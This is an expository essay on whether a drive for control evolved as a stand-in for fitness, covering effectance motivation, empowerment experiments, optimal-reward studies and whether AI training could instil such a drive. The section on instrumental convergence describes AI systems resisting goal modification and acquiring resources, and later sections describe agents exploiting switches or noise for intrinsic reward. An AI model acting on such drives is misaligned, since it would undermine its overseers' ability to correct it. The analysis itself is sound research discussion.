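# The drive for control as an evolved stand-in for fitness, and whether AI training could produce one

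## What is meant by a drive for control

A drive for control is a lasting motive to gain or keep influence over one's surroundings, whether or not that influence serves a present goal. Psychologists have written about similar motives since the early twentieth century, because children and many animals work hard at things that bring them no food or obvious safety. One possible explanation is that evolution favored the motive because control helps with nearly anything an animal may need later. An animal that simply likes having control may therefore do better than one that must work out its use in each case. Since 2008, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have made the related claim that control would be useful to a capable system with almost any goal. Together, these ideas raise the question of whether training could make a machine seek control for its own sake, as evolution perhaps made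 animals do.

Both groups of writers talk about "drives", and they do not mean the same thing by the word, so the vocabulary needs some care.

### Effectance motivation

In the 1940s and early 1950s the psychologist Clark Hull traced all behaviour back to bodily needs. Hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain were the primary drives, and whatever reduced one of them acted as a reward. Anything that regularly came just before such a reward became rewarding too, which psychologists call secondary reinforcement. Psychoanalysts, meanwhile, concentrated on sex and aggression.

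*Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) reviews the main observations that fitted these theories badly. Under certain conditions, hungry rats explored an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and rats endured the pain of an electrified grid to reach a new place. Monkeys pressed a bar to look out of a window. In 1950, Harlow, Harlow and Meyer gave rhesus monkeys a complicated mechanical latch. Over many hours of handling it, the monkeys learned to open it without error, though they got no food or water for doing so.

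A follower of Hull could reply that these animals had learned earlier in life that exploring leads to food. Barto gives two reasons why most psychologists rejected that reply. The first is that children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn this. The second is that a secondary reward stops motivating behavior unless it continues to be paired with the primary reward, while the chance to explore remains motivating without such pairing. The second reason is probably harder to answer, since it does not depend on a guess about how much a newborn could already have learned.

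Some psychologists responded by adding drives for curiosity, manipulation and activity to the list. Robert White, a psychologist at Harvard, thought this would stretch the idea of a drive beyond recognition. Exploration doesn't correct a bodily deficit, and it usually tails off rather than ending as hunger does with a meal. An exploring animal may even look for more of the novelty that excites it, which is hard to explain if relief is the only reward. In *Motivation reconsidered*, White (1959) proposed instead to group these urges under competence, by which he meant effective interaction with the environment. He called the motive behind them effectance motivation, the urge to have effects on the environment and to become competent in dealing with it. In a passage that Barto quotes, White describes it as "what the neuromuscular system wants to do when it is otherwise unoccupied". He thought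 Hull's focus on bodily needs left out a large part of waking life, but not that Hull was simply wrong.

Others had described similar ideas before him. In a 1901 treatise on play, Karl Groos wrote of a demand "to be ourselves the producers of effects". Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) find a forerunner in Robert Woodworth, who stressed the "pleasure of being a cause" in 1918.

Effectance motivation is closely related to a drive for control but differs from it. Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, take effectance to be the observation that one's own action causes consequences, including unintended ones, and note that White originally required those consequences to be novel. A baby who pushes a cup off the table gets this kind of satisfaction, though presumably less of it by the tenth time. A control drive would also cover the wish to keep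 influence that is neither new nor in use, such as the access a spare key gives to a house one seldom visits.

### Proximate and ultimate causes

The monkey's work at the latch has both a proximate and an ultimate cause. The proximate cause is the mechanism that moves the animal, in this case something in its nervous system that makes handling objects rewarding. The ultimate cause is the reason selection favoured that mechanism, which may be that the monkey's ancestors, by handling things, learned skills that helped them survive and breed. In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen divided such explanations into four kinds. Konner (2021) lists them as answers to "why did the organism do that?": the kind of animal it is, what selection shaped the behaviour for, how the behaviour develops, and what triggers and physiological mechanisms produce it.

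Pain shows how the two causes fit together. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) observe in *Empowerment* that an animal burned by a fire feels pain and reacts, without considering how the burn will affect its chances of survival. Pain is a proxy, something easier to detect than the real target and usually correlated with it. The target is fitness, an organism's expected success in passing on its genes, which an animal has no sense organ to detect.

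A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means to another goal. A monkey may want control as a final goal even though the ultimate cause of that desire is that control helped its ancestors to breed. Despite the similar terms, an ultimate cause is part of the species' history, not one of the individual's motives, so it does not follow that the monkey "really" wants fitness.

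Knowing a behavior's ultimate cause doesn't tell us which mechanism produces it, either. Barto says the dispute over Hull's theory was about whether exploring appeals to an animal because it has led to food and safety in that animal's own past, or because evolution built the appeal in. The dispute was not about whether exploration helps animals survive, which it clearly does when they are suitably cautious.

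### Reward, value and policy

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, has precise terms for this difference. At each step, the learner takes an action in some situation and receives a number, called the reward. The reward function is the rule that scores events to produce this number. The policy is the rule by which the learner picks an action in each situation. Learning adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over the future, usually with later rewards counting for less. The value function is the learner's estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation.

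Suppose a rat's reward function gives 1 for eating a pellet and 0 for everything else, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. Standing at an open door three steps from the pellet gives no reward, but it has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, because the rat can go on to eat the pellet. Once the rat has learned this value, the jump in value when the door opens can act as a reward, and the rat will learn to open doors. This is a more exact form of Hull's secondary reinforcement.

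Barto adds that in an animal, the reward function is part of the nervous system. The brain scores the pellet, and it can in principle score anything it can register, including signs that the animal has had an effect. Lintunen and colleagues give an example from machine learning, published by Raileanu and Rocktäschel in 2020. The reward is the size of the change between one observation and the next, divided by the square root of the number of times the learner has been in the resulting situation. The same change therefore earns half as much on the fourth visit as on the first, which captures White's requirement of novelty. The system also learns to ignore features of its surroundings that it cannot affect, so it gets little reward for watching things change on their own.

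Such a learner may seek control because its reward function scores control directly, or because its value function has come to rate control highly as a state that food and safety tend to follow.

### Control as a means

Instrumental convergence is the claim that a few means, such as survival, resources and control, serve most final goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version in *The basic AI drives* (2008), arguing that almost all AI systems that strive to act as rational economic agents would protect their goals from modification. He also described drives to avoid harm and to acquire resources, by which he meant space, time, matter and free energy. He reasoned that "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources" (quoted in *Instrumental convergence*, a reference page on the web forum LessWrong). In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom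 stated the claim more generally and called it the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that certain means raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Both arguments were informal, and other researchers have since proved theorems about parts of the claim.

Omohundro's word "drives" is unfortunate here, because he was describing what a system would do in pursuit of some other goal, which is far from what White meant. In an example from LessWrong, people on an aeroplane bought tickets because they wanted to go somewhere, not because they have a standing urge to buy tickets. Likewise, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips will gather metal and energy because these help it make paperclips. A separate desire for resources would even get in its way, since it might then hoard metal that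 it could have turned into paperclips.

An agent with a drive for control wants control as an end, so it will give something up to keep control even when control is no longer useful. An agent that wants control only as a means will let it go at that point, much as a chess program that normally guards its pawns will sacrifice one to reach checkmate. Because control is useful most of the time, the two agents will mostly behave alike, and an observer may have to wait for an unusual case, or set one up, to tell them apart.

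### Empowerment: control in bits

All of this treats control as a quantity an agent can have more or less of. A simple but rough way to measure it is to count the actions open to the agent. Players of the board game Othello do roughly this when they try to maintain high "mobility", the number of moves available to them. The count is misleading when several actions lead to the same result, or when one action can have several results.

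Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, a conference paper from 2005, dealt with this by borrowing from the mathematical theory of communication. They treated an agent's actions as a message, its later sensations as the message received, and the world in between as the channel. The capacity of a channel is the most information that it can carry. Empowerment is the capacity of this particular channel: the most information an agent's actions can send to what it later senses, measured in bits. In symbols,

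$$E = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S), \qquad I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

A is the action, or a sequence of actions, and S is what the agent senses afterwards. H(S) is the uncertainty about what the agent will sense, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The difference, I(A; S), is the information that the action and the sensation share. It depends on p(a), the probability that the agent chooses each action, and "max" means using the probabilities that make I(A; S) largest.

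In a world where every action has exactly one outcome, knowing the action removes all uncertainty about the outcome. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach and tell apart. For example, an agent on a line of squares might have two moves, and on each it can step left, step right or stay. From the middle of a long line it can reach five squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. On the end square, beside a wall, a step into the wall leaves it where it was, so it can reach only three squares and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. One square away from the end, it can reach four squares, and its empowerment is exactly 2 bits. Empowerment rises with distance from the wall over these first squares, so an agent that moved to raise its empowerment would walk away from the wall.

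The maximum in the formula matters even in this example. Two steps allow nine sequences of moves, and some squares can be reached by more than one sequence. If the agent in the middle picked among the nine at random, it would finish near its starting point more often than far from it, and its moves would carry only about 2.20 bits. To reach the maximum of 2.32 bits, it has to choose so that all five squares are equally likely.

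Empowerment counts only influence that the agent can perceive. In a grid world described by Salge and colleagues, an agent that can push a box but cannot sense where it is has the same empowerment as if the box were absent. Once the agent can sense the box, it has more empowerment on squares near the box than elsewhere. Empowerment also measures what an agent could do. The agent in the middle of the line has 2.32 bits of empowerment even if it never moves, whereas effectance, as White described it, comes from effects that somebody actually produces.

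One weakness, as Salge and colleagues point out, is that if the agent looks only one step ahead, a locked room whose walls are a step away scores as well as an open field.

An agent's empowerment can be measured without knowing whether the agent wants it. A prisoner, for example, has little empowerment whatever he wants. Empowerment becomes a motive only if something in the agent pushes it towards situations where its empowerment is high. Klyubin and colleagues suggested that natural selection may have favoured such a tendency.

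### Cached drives and cached values

In computing, a cache stores results for reuse. A web browser, for example, saves the pictures from a page so that it need not fetch them again on the next visit. This is faster, but the saved copy may be out of date if the page has changed. A cached drive is a motive that similarly stores a result, such as "control is usually useful", so that an agent need not work it out from its goals each time the matter comes up.

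People use "cached" for two kinds of stored value. One kind is learned during a lifetime. The rat's figure of 0.73 for the open door is an example. It came from experience and further experience can change it, so once the pellet is gone, the figure will sink towards zero after enough wasted trips. The other kind is inborn. If the rat's reward function gives points for open doors as such, wasted trips will not remove them, because the rat never learned them from pellets. "Cached" is a looser metaphor here, since nobody did the calculation. Animals that happened to like control would have left more descendants, and the liking would have spread as if someone had worked out the answer and saved it. The two facts that counted against Hull, early appearance and persistence without further reward, are rough tests for telling an inborn drive from a learned value.

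In people the two are probably mixed. Deci and Ryan (2000) regard the need for competence as innate, but class dominance and acquisitiveness as acquired motives. They think the desire for achievement combines an inborn core with learned concerns such as winning approval. So even if everyone is born wanting to have effects on the world, it would not follow that everyone is born wanting power over other people.

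This leaves two questions. Did evolution store in humans and other animals the result that control is usually worth having, or can narrower instincts and ordinary learning account for what White described? Could gradient-based training, which adjusts a neural network's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that improves a score, store the same result in a machine?

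## The case that evolution built in a general drive for control

Natural selection gives an animal very little guidance about what to do next. It works through births and deaths, so its effect on a behaviour comes late, and an animal that makes a fatal mistake cannot try again. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) adds that populations are finite and often very small compared with the number of ways an animal could behave. Selection therefore cannot have tested a separate response to every situation in advance.

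An animal also can't make up for this by working out how each act will affect its number of descendants. Salge and colleagues give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would say is better to own than not, even if they have no bottle to open. People don't reach this answer by imagining their lives with and without the corkscrew and comparing how many children they have in each. Jacob Cannell (2022), in the LessWrong essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, estimates how far ahead a brain would have to plan. He multiplies the rate of the fastest synchronized brain rhythms, about 100 cycles a second, by 32 years, or about a billion seconds, to get roughly 100 billion neural cycles between birth and reproduction. He argues that this is far too many for a brain that runs on 20 watts to plan across. Thirty-two is rather late for a first child, but halving the figure would still leave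 about 50 billion cycles.

A creature in this position would benefit from an immediate inner signal that stands in for fitness. Klyubin and his co-authors wanted this signal to be local, so that a creature could get it from what it knows of its near surroundings and near future. They also wanted it to be universal, with one definition for every kind of body and way of life. Universality matters because bodies change, and a drive tied to a particular whisker is useless to descendants that have lost it. Salge and colleagues add that the signal should not refer to any task, because the creature cannot know which task will come next.

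Control over what one senses seems to fit this description. To estimate its empowerment, a creature needs to know only how its actions will affect its senses, and the formula includes no terms for food, mates or predators. In their 2005 conference paper, Klyubin and colleagues proposed that "there exist a local and universal utility function which may help individuals survive", and suggested empowerment as a candidate. (A utility function assigns each situation a score for how desirable it is.) They thought that such a function would also speed up evolution by smoothing the fitness landscape, an imaginary map on which each point is a possible design of organism and the height of the ground is its fitness. Where the landscape is rugged, most small changes in design bring no gain. A slightly longer reach, for example, may do little for an animal by itself, but an animal that already looks for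 things it can affect will probably find a use for it within its lifetime.

The paper gives three examples of such signals, each specific to one kind of creature. A bacterium that feeds on sugar lives longer where there is more of it, so it has more chances to move to places where it can reproduce. A chimpanzee with high status has a wider choice of mates. A person with money can do more things. Sugar, status and money have little in common except that each brings options, and the paper suggests that empowerment unites them.

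The examples are weaker evidence than they look. A bacterium that swims towards sugar needs to detect only sugar, and it would behave the same way whether or not sugar increased its options. The 2008 paper answers that a general drive might guide behaviour first and then "crystallize" into specialized drives where these prove useful. But in bacteria, the attraction to sugar could just as well have evolved with no general drive before or after it. The examples do support a more modest claim that the argument needs, which is that many of the things creatures pursue tend to increase their options.

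### Control and staying alive

A drive that stood in for fitness would at least have to keep its owner alive. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv note in their 2005 companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, that once a predator has eaten an agent, all the agent's actions have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero. An agent that seeks empowerment therefore avoids death without being told to.

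Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, build a longer argument on this. An animal's senses, limbs and brain are parts of the world and can break, sometimes beyond repair. Christov-Moore and colleagues call an agent mortal if it can enter a state from which it cannot recover. Since no action leads out of such a state, empowerment there is zero, and they infer that agents with more empowerment will on average be better at avoiding it. They also expect an agent that looks far ahead to avoid injuries and dead ends that would narrow its options long before they killed it. They do not test these claims, but they propose a framework of simulated agents for doing so.

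Empowerment is less closely connected to safety than this suggests. Suppose a deadly pit replaces the wall at the end of the agent's line of squares, and the agent still has two moves. From the square beside the pit, it can end up on any of three safe squares or in the pit. If falling in produces a distinct sensation, that makes four outcomes, or 2 bits. When the wall was there, the same square gave it only three outcomes, or 1.58 bits. Looking further ahead does not help, because the pit always adds one outcome that the wall doesn't. The agent will not jump in, since its empowerment in the pit would be zero, but it will prefer being beside a pit to being beside a wall. Most animals presumably have the opposite preference, which suggests that they also have some more specific fear.

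### What the simulations found

A harder requirement is that a local signal should correlate with advantages further off. In the companion paper, Klyubin and colleagues tested this with a maze of 100 cells. The agent could step to a neighbouring cell or stay where it was, and it sensed its own position. With five moves it could reach 11 cells from the worst starting point and 46 from the best, so its empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits. They then compared each cell's empowerment over ten moves with its average distance from all the other cells, which requires a map of the whole maze to calculate. Cells with high empowerment mostly had a short average distance, so an agent that sought empowerment would have moved to the well-connected parts of the maze.

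However, ten moves is not very local in so small a maze, since an agent starting from the best cell can reach 85 of the 100 cells within that limit. Salge and colleagues report that Anthony and others found a similar relation in 2008 in a world with a box to push and in large random networks, but it broke down when the box was beyond the agent's horizon. As of 2013, nobody had worked out in general when the relation holds.

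The other 2005 paper reports two experiments in which simulated evolution designed parts of an agent's body. The agent lived on an endless grid with a source at the centre, whose signal weakened with distance. In the sensor experiment, the agent's possible moves were fixed, and it could take one step in any of four directions or stay still. Its sensor had up to 20 sampling points scattered around the agent and detected only which point had the strongest signal. The program began with five random sensors. In each of 1,000 generations, it made copies with points added or removed, then kept the five best. It scored each sensor by the agent's empowerment over four moves, minus a tiny penalty for each sampling point.

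Different sensors evolved in different places. At the source, and ten squares to one side of it, the best sensors clustered their points around the source, so the agent could tell roughly where it was. Empowerment there was 4.32 bits, the most that 20 possible readings can carry. Twenty squares out in both directions, four moves barely change the agent's position relative to the source. Sensors there gave only the bearing of the source, and empowerment fell to 2.81 bits, equivalent to seven distinguishable outcomes.

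In the second experiment, the sensor was fixed, with 16 readings, and the agent's set of moves evolved. Near the source, four moves were enough to produce any of the 16 readings at will. Further out, where the agent could not reach the far side of the source in time, the program cut the set to two or three moves. Many different sets tied for best, whereas the best sensors for most starting places came out almost the same in every run. Salge and colleagues report that Klyubin and colleagues suggested a reason for this difference. An agent must take information in whatever form it finds it in the world, but it can choose freely among its own actions, so almost any set of moves will work.

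Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, let agents alter the world to suit their bodies, rather than the reverse. A climbing agent and a flying agent each rearranged a world of blocks to increase its empowerment. Each produced a world that gave its own kind more empowerment than it gave the other kind.

These results show that very different bodies can be optimized for empowerment, and that doing so produces designs and surroundings that suit the body. They cannot show that natural selection favors empowerment. The sensor and actuator experiments used empowerment as the score, and the program had no food, predators or offspring.

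### Acting as if, or calculating

By 2013, Salge and colleagues had separated two claims about living things that the earlier papers had combined. Their behavioural hypothesis is that evolved organisms "in absence of specific goals behave as if they were maximising their empowerment". Their evolutionary hypothesis is that adaptation of the body increases an organism's empowerment.

The words "as if" in the behavioural hypothesis allow a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, an animal actually computes its empowerment, while on the weak reading it only acts as though it did, perhaps using an approximation that takes less computation. Salge and colleagues endorse only the weak reading for biology, and mention the strong one mainly because an artificial agent can be programmed to do the calculation. An exact calculation would be demanding for a brain, since with five possible actions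 there are 3,125 sequences of five moves to consider, and almost ten million sequences of ten.

The weak reading is easier to believe but less informative, because it would be true both of an animal with a single general liking for control and of one with many separate likings, for high perches, loose objects, high rank and so on, that happened to produce the same behaviour. Only the first animal has a control drive in the full sense. Restricting the hypothesis to animals without specific goals also protects it from many counterexamples, since a rat that ignores an open door may be hungry. Salge and colleagues concede that the wording may be too general to test until someone applies it to a particular case. They suggest showing that empowerment produces lifelike behaviour, predicting animals' actions from how those actions affect their empowerment, and checking whether the situations people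 prefer have high empowerment.

Researchers have made progress on the first of these suggestions. For years, they could compute empowerment only in worlds not much richer than the maze. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) get round this in *Scaling Empowered Agents* by having an agent learn a set of skills while a second part of the program predicts, from the results, which skill the agent was using. The more skills this second part can tell apart when the agent starts from a given place, the higher the agent's estimated empowerment there. The agent then learns to move to places with high estimates. They tested this in Crafter, a survival game with 17 possible actions, including gathering materials, making tools, fighting, eating and drinking. The agents received no reward for any of these, yet they gathered resources, made and used tools, and built houses at night when enemies appeared.

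This is the most lifelike behaviour that empowerment has produced so far in this line of work, and it gives some support to the weak reading. But Ji and colleagues counted only control over the items the agent carries. They left out health, hunger and thirst because control over those includes the ability to lower them as well as raise them, so an agent seeking it might learn to make itself ill. The researchers therefore decided in advance which kinds of control were worth having. If animals have a similar drive, selection must have restricted it in a similar way, and the more selection had to specify, the less the drive differs from an ordinary instinct.

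### Whether selection for something else raises empowerment

The evolutionary hypothesis starts from the premise that processing information uses resources. Salge and colleagues credit Polani with the argument that selection should remove senses that register nothing an organism can affect and movements whose results it cannot perceive, because both waste effort. Fish that live in permanent darkness, for example, have little use for good eyes but would benefit from making sounds and hearing the echoes. The argument concerns adaptation on average, so it allows for exceptions such as parasites that lose eyes and limbs as they adapt to life inside a host.

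Salge and colleagues also proposed a test, which was to evolve agents for some other objective and measure whether their empowerment rises along the way. Grasso and Bongard (2022), in *Empowered Neural Cellular Automata*, came close to running this test. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that update step by step based on the states of their neighbours. In their version, a small neural network supplied the update rule. Each automaton began as a single live cell on a 25-by-25 grid and had 50 steps to grow into a square. Its cells could also send signals to one another. Grasso and Bongard treated a cell's signal as its action and the average signal of its neighbours as its sensation. They measured empowerment as the information shared between the actions in the first half of growth and the sensations in the second half.

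The experiment had four versions, each run 25 times with 400 automata for 2,000 generations. Two versions selected only for matching the square, one only for empowerment, and one for both. In the two shape-only versions, the empowerment of the best automata rose even though nothing selected for it, as the evolutionary hypothesis predicts. In the empowerment-only version, the automata at first came closer to matching the square, then stopped getting closer.

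The result is encouraging, but it concerns simulated tissue rather than an animal. Grasso and Bongard also measured the information in the signals that cells actually sent, whereas empowerment is the most information they could have sent. Two signals can share information because something else drives both, so the rise may mean that the cells became more synchronized without any cell gaining more influence over its neighbours.

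The same experiment bears on the idea that empowerment speeds up evolution. Automata selected for both shape and empowerment matched the square better than those selected for shape alone, and results were similar for four other shapes and a larger grid. Grasso and Bongard (2023), in *Selection for short-term empowerment accelerates the evolution of homeostatic neural cellular automata*, found that the benefit was larger when they measured empowerment over shorter delays, and that the resulting automata were more stable. However, both studies used empowerment as a selection criterion. The automata had no motive to pursue it, whereas the 2005 hypothesis was about individuals that pursue empowerment during their lives.

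### Curiosity, status and fun

Cannell's claim is much broader than either of Salge and colleagues' hypotheses. He holds that human drives for power, knowledge, self-actualization, social status, curiosity and even fun all derive from empowerment, and that most of the apparent complexity of human values comes from this one principle. He mainly argues that a safe AI could aim to empower people without first learning everything they value, but his claim about human motives can be judged separately.

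He gives a short derivation for each of several motives. Curiosity follows because an agent must be able to predict the world to steer it, so a newborn must first find out what its own body does and then explore. Status follows because social animals exert much of their influence over the future through other individuals. As for fun, he regards video games as superstimuli for empowerment, much as sweets are for an appetite that evolved on fruit. He also cites a 2020 study in which Matusch, Ba and Hafner reported that empowerment and related measures are better than the games' own scores at explaining how people play.

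Curiosity is the hardest of these to derive. Salge and colleagues say that empowerment is not designed to make an agent explore, so they treat it as a complement to theories of curiosity. It ranks situations once the agent knows what its actions do there, and an agent with plenty of options in a small, familiar area may have no reason to leave, even if it knows little about the rest of the world. Cannell could reply that an agent that plans well over a long enough horizon would see that knowledge brings options later, but the newborn in his own example cannot yet predict the results of its movements, let alone the value of learning about them. Evolution would probably have had to supply some curiosity directly. Cannell can accept this, because he told Steven Byrnes, a critic of the essay, that he too means only that creatures act as if they sought empowerment.

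Cannell allows exceptions to empowerment, and he points out that organisms driven by it alone would never mate. The main exception he names is sexual attraction after maturity. The others are empathy, love and altruism, which tie people to their families and allies. These exceptions make evolutionary sense because sex and the care of children and kin affect the number of surviving descendants fairly directly, so selection had strong and frequent feedback for shaping those motives. A general stand-in for fitness should matter most in the long stretches of life where feedback is scarce. But the same reasoning implies that eating, drinking and escaping from predators should also have their own drives, as they do, which leaves the general drive with less to explain than the essay's title suggests.

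### Switches, notebooks and empty messages

If a general drive for control existed in a pure form, it would sometimes lead to badly misguided behavior. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) collects cases in which artificial agents with general rewards of this kind would get stuck. An agent rewarded for empowerment may spend its time flipping a switch with many settings, because the switch responds at once and every setting looks different. An agent rewarded for surprise may keep watching a source of random noise.

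Writing in a notebook is just as tempting. If an agent can write any of ten symbols and read them later, each symbol is worth 3.32 bits. Three random symbols are therefore worth almost 10 bits, compared with 6.41 bits for ten moves from the best cell in the maze. Two agents can also both earn the highest possible reward by exchanging meaningless messages, with one sending random words and the other giving a fixed reply to each word.

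Belikov compares the agent at its switch to people who cannot stop playing computer games, which are also full of outcomes that the player can control. On this view, the failure slightly supports the theory as an account of human beings, since a drive for control that evolved as a stand-in for fitness should misfire when someone builds a device that offers control without fitness. But a liking for novelty or for learned rewards could also keep people playing.

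Belikov doubts that any change to the agent itself will solve the problem, and proposes changing its environment instead so that every action uses energy. When energy runs low, the agent's movements become erratic or some of its actions stop working. This lowers its empowerment, giving it a reason to leave the switch and find food. Animals have always lived under such limits, which may be part of why a drive for control could have served them well. He has described experiments to test the idea but has not yet reported results. An agent might just recharge and return to its switch, in which case the limits would keep it alive without making its play any more useful.

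## When a built-in drive does better than pursuing fitness directly

Suppose one animal wants only descendants, while another also likes opening things. The first will still open a log if it expects grubs inside, and it wastes no effort on logs it knows are empty. A control drive could have evolved as a stand-in for fitness only if the second animal's extra liking sometimes helps, despite this apparent disadvantage. Researchers in reinforcement learning have tested whether such likings can help by giving simulated animals thousands of different reward functions and counting how much each animal eats.

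### The optimal reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the score that makes a life successful from the reward that the learner works for. An engineer who builds a robot normally uses one number for both. In an animal the two come apart, as pain and fitness do. They asked which reward function would bring a given learner the most fitness, and called this the optimal reward function. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, wrote it as

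$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in R_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\,E\rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

A is the agent, including its memory and learning rule, r_A is a reward function, and R_A is the set of reward functions the agent could have. E stood for empowerment earlier, but here it is an environment drawn from P, the distribution of environments the agent may have to live in. ⟨A(r_A), E⟩ means the agent living in that environment with that reward function, h is the history of one such life, and F(h) is the fitness of that life. The inner 𝔼 averages over the ways a life can turn out by chance, and the outer 𝔼 averages over environments. The "arg max" picks the reward function with the highest average fitness.

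The set R_A always includes a fitness-based reward function, which rewards only events that raise fitness. The optimal reward function in R_A therefore does at least as well as this one. If it does better, selection will favour animals that like something besides events that directly raise their fitness.

The formula involves two searches, one inside the other. Selection searches for a reward function. Because this function stays fixed for the agent's life, it can store only what holds across environments, such as "food comes in boxes". During its life, the agent searches for a good value function, which can store local facts such as where the boxes are.

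### Boxes that start out empty

The first experiment in the 2010 paper takes place on a 6-by-6 grid, which barriers divide into four rooms. Boxes stand in two of the four corners, so there are six possible environments. The agent can move in four directions, open a box or eat. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent has to eat during that step, before the food escapes. An open box has a 10% chance of closing on each step. Each meal adds 1 to fitness.

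The agent uses Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward of each action in each situation and updates the estimate after each step. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. Each assigned a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of the agent's hunger and the state of the two boxes, so a function could reward a full stomach or an open box, but not being in a particular place. They ran two versions of the experiment and averaged fitness over 200 sampled environments. In one, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and food was available throughout. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000, so nothing it did in the first half of its life could raise its fitness until the second half.

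The best reward function beat the best fitness-based one in both versions. These are the rewards it gave at each step:

| Agent and boxes | Food throughout | Food in second half only |
|---|---|---|
| Fed, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Fed, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
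| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

In the second version, every reward for a hungry agent is negative. Only the differences between rewards matter, because adding the same amount to all of them does not change which behaviour is best. A hungry agent gets −0.01 when a box is half-open and −0.05 otherwise, so opening a box raises its reward by 0.04. The agent therefore spends the first half of its life running between two empty boxes and opening them. When food appears at step 10,000, it has already learned the route and collects meals at a nearly constant rate. The agent with the best fitness-based reward gets −0.01 whenever it is hungry, whatever state the boxes are in. It collects meals slowly at first and speeds up as it learns that opening boxes leads to food.

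Singh and colleagues compare the empty half to a period of play early in life. The liking for boxes has to last throughout that period, but a learned value would probably fade, like the rat's learned value for the open door. Shaping rewards, which engineers add to speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best, have the same problem. They act like a head start in the learner's estimates, which experience gradually erases. A shaping reward for opening boxes would help here only if its effect outlasted the 10,000 steps without food.

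The researchers designed this world to make the effect visible. They set the chance of a box closing so that running between two boxes would bring more food than waiting at one, and their reward functions could depend only on hunger and boxes. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding a means to an end can help, but not how often it would help in nature.

### Water and worms

In the 2009 paper, Singh and colleagues used the same grid to study thirst. Food was always in one corner and water in another. A thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink its thirst returned with a probability of 10% on each step. Fitness counted only the steps on which the agent was not hungry, so drinking did not directly increase it. The agent lived for 75,000 steps, and the researchers tried 3,240 reward functions based on hunger and thirst.

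The best of these reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.05 if it was thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. It gave a fed agent 1.0 if thirsty and 0.5 if not, though an agent is rarely fed for long. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst in a hungry agent, but only a narrow range of penalties helped, and the best was 0.04. Some other reward functions kept the agent free of thirst for much longer, but the agent then ate too rarely.

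The gain was much larger in the second experiment of the 2010 paper. A bird lives for 10,000 steps on a 3-by-3 grid divided into three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. It cannot see the worm until it reaches the same square. When it eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird learns a model of its world and plans with it, but the model's predictions are based on what the bird senses now, not on what it sensed earlier, so the bird cannot keep track of which corridors it has just found empty.

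Singh and colleagues built the bird's reward from two parts. The first part was 1 after a meal and 0 otherwise. The second was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation, so repeating an action immediately earned 0 and repeating it after ten steps earned 0.9. They used the search to set the weight of each part.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not taken recently | Average worms eaten |
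|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating worms usually ate almost none, because its model kept predicting a worm where it had found one before, and it got stuck acting on that prediction. A bird that moved at random avoided this problem and ate about 60. The best reward function raised the total to nearly seven times that by making the bird search the corridors systematically.

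### Why only a limited agent gains

Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, explains that replacing fitness with a different reward function can help only a bounded agent. An agent is bounded if limits on its time, knowledge or computation keep it from behaving as well as possible. An unbounded agent always makes the best use of whatever it has sensed. If its reward is fitness, it already achieves the most fitness that its environment allows, so no other reward function can do better.

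Sorg tested the idea by giving the bird a visible worm and varying how many steps ahead it could plan, from none to nine. Planning eight steps ahead is always enough to find a way to the worm, so no change to the reward function helped a bird that could do so. A bird that plans no steps ahead acts at random whatever its reward function is, so no change helped it either. At planning depths in between, the bird is often too far from the worm for any plan to reach it. If only worms are rewarded, all actions then look equally good, but an added reward for actions not taken recently makes the bird explore. In some cases this reward helped at least as much as planning two steps further.

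He also went back to the version with a hidden worm and added a bird that remembers which corridors it has checked. Over lives of 200,000 steps, this bird ate 0.115 worms per step, compared with 0.0745 for the forgetful bird with the best reward function and 0.006 for one that moved at random. A good drive made up for much of the missing memory, but not all of it.

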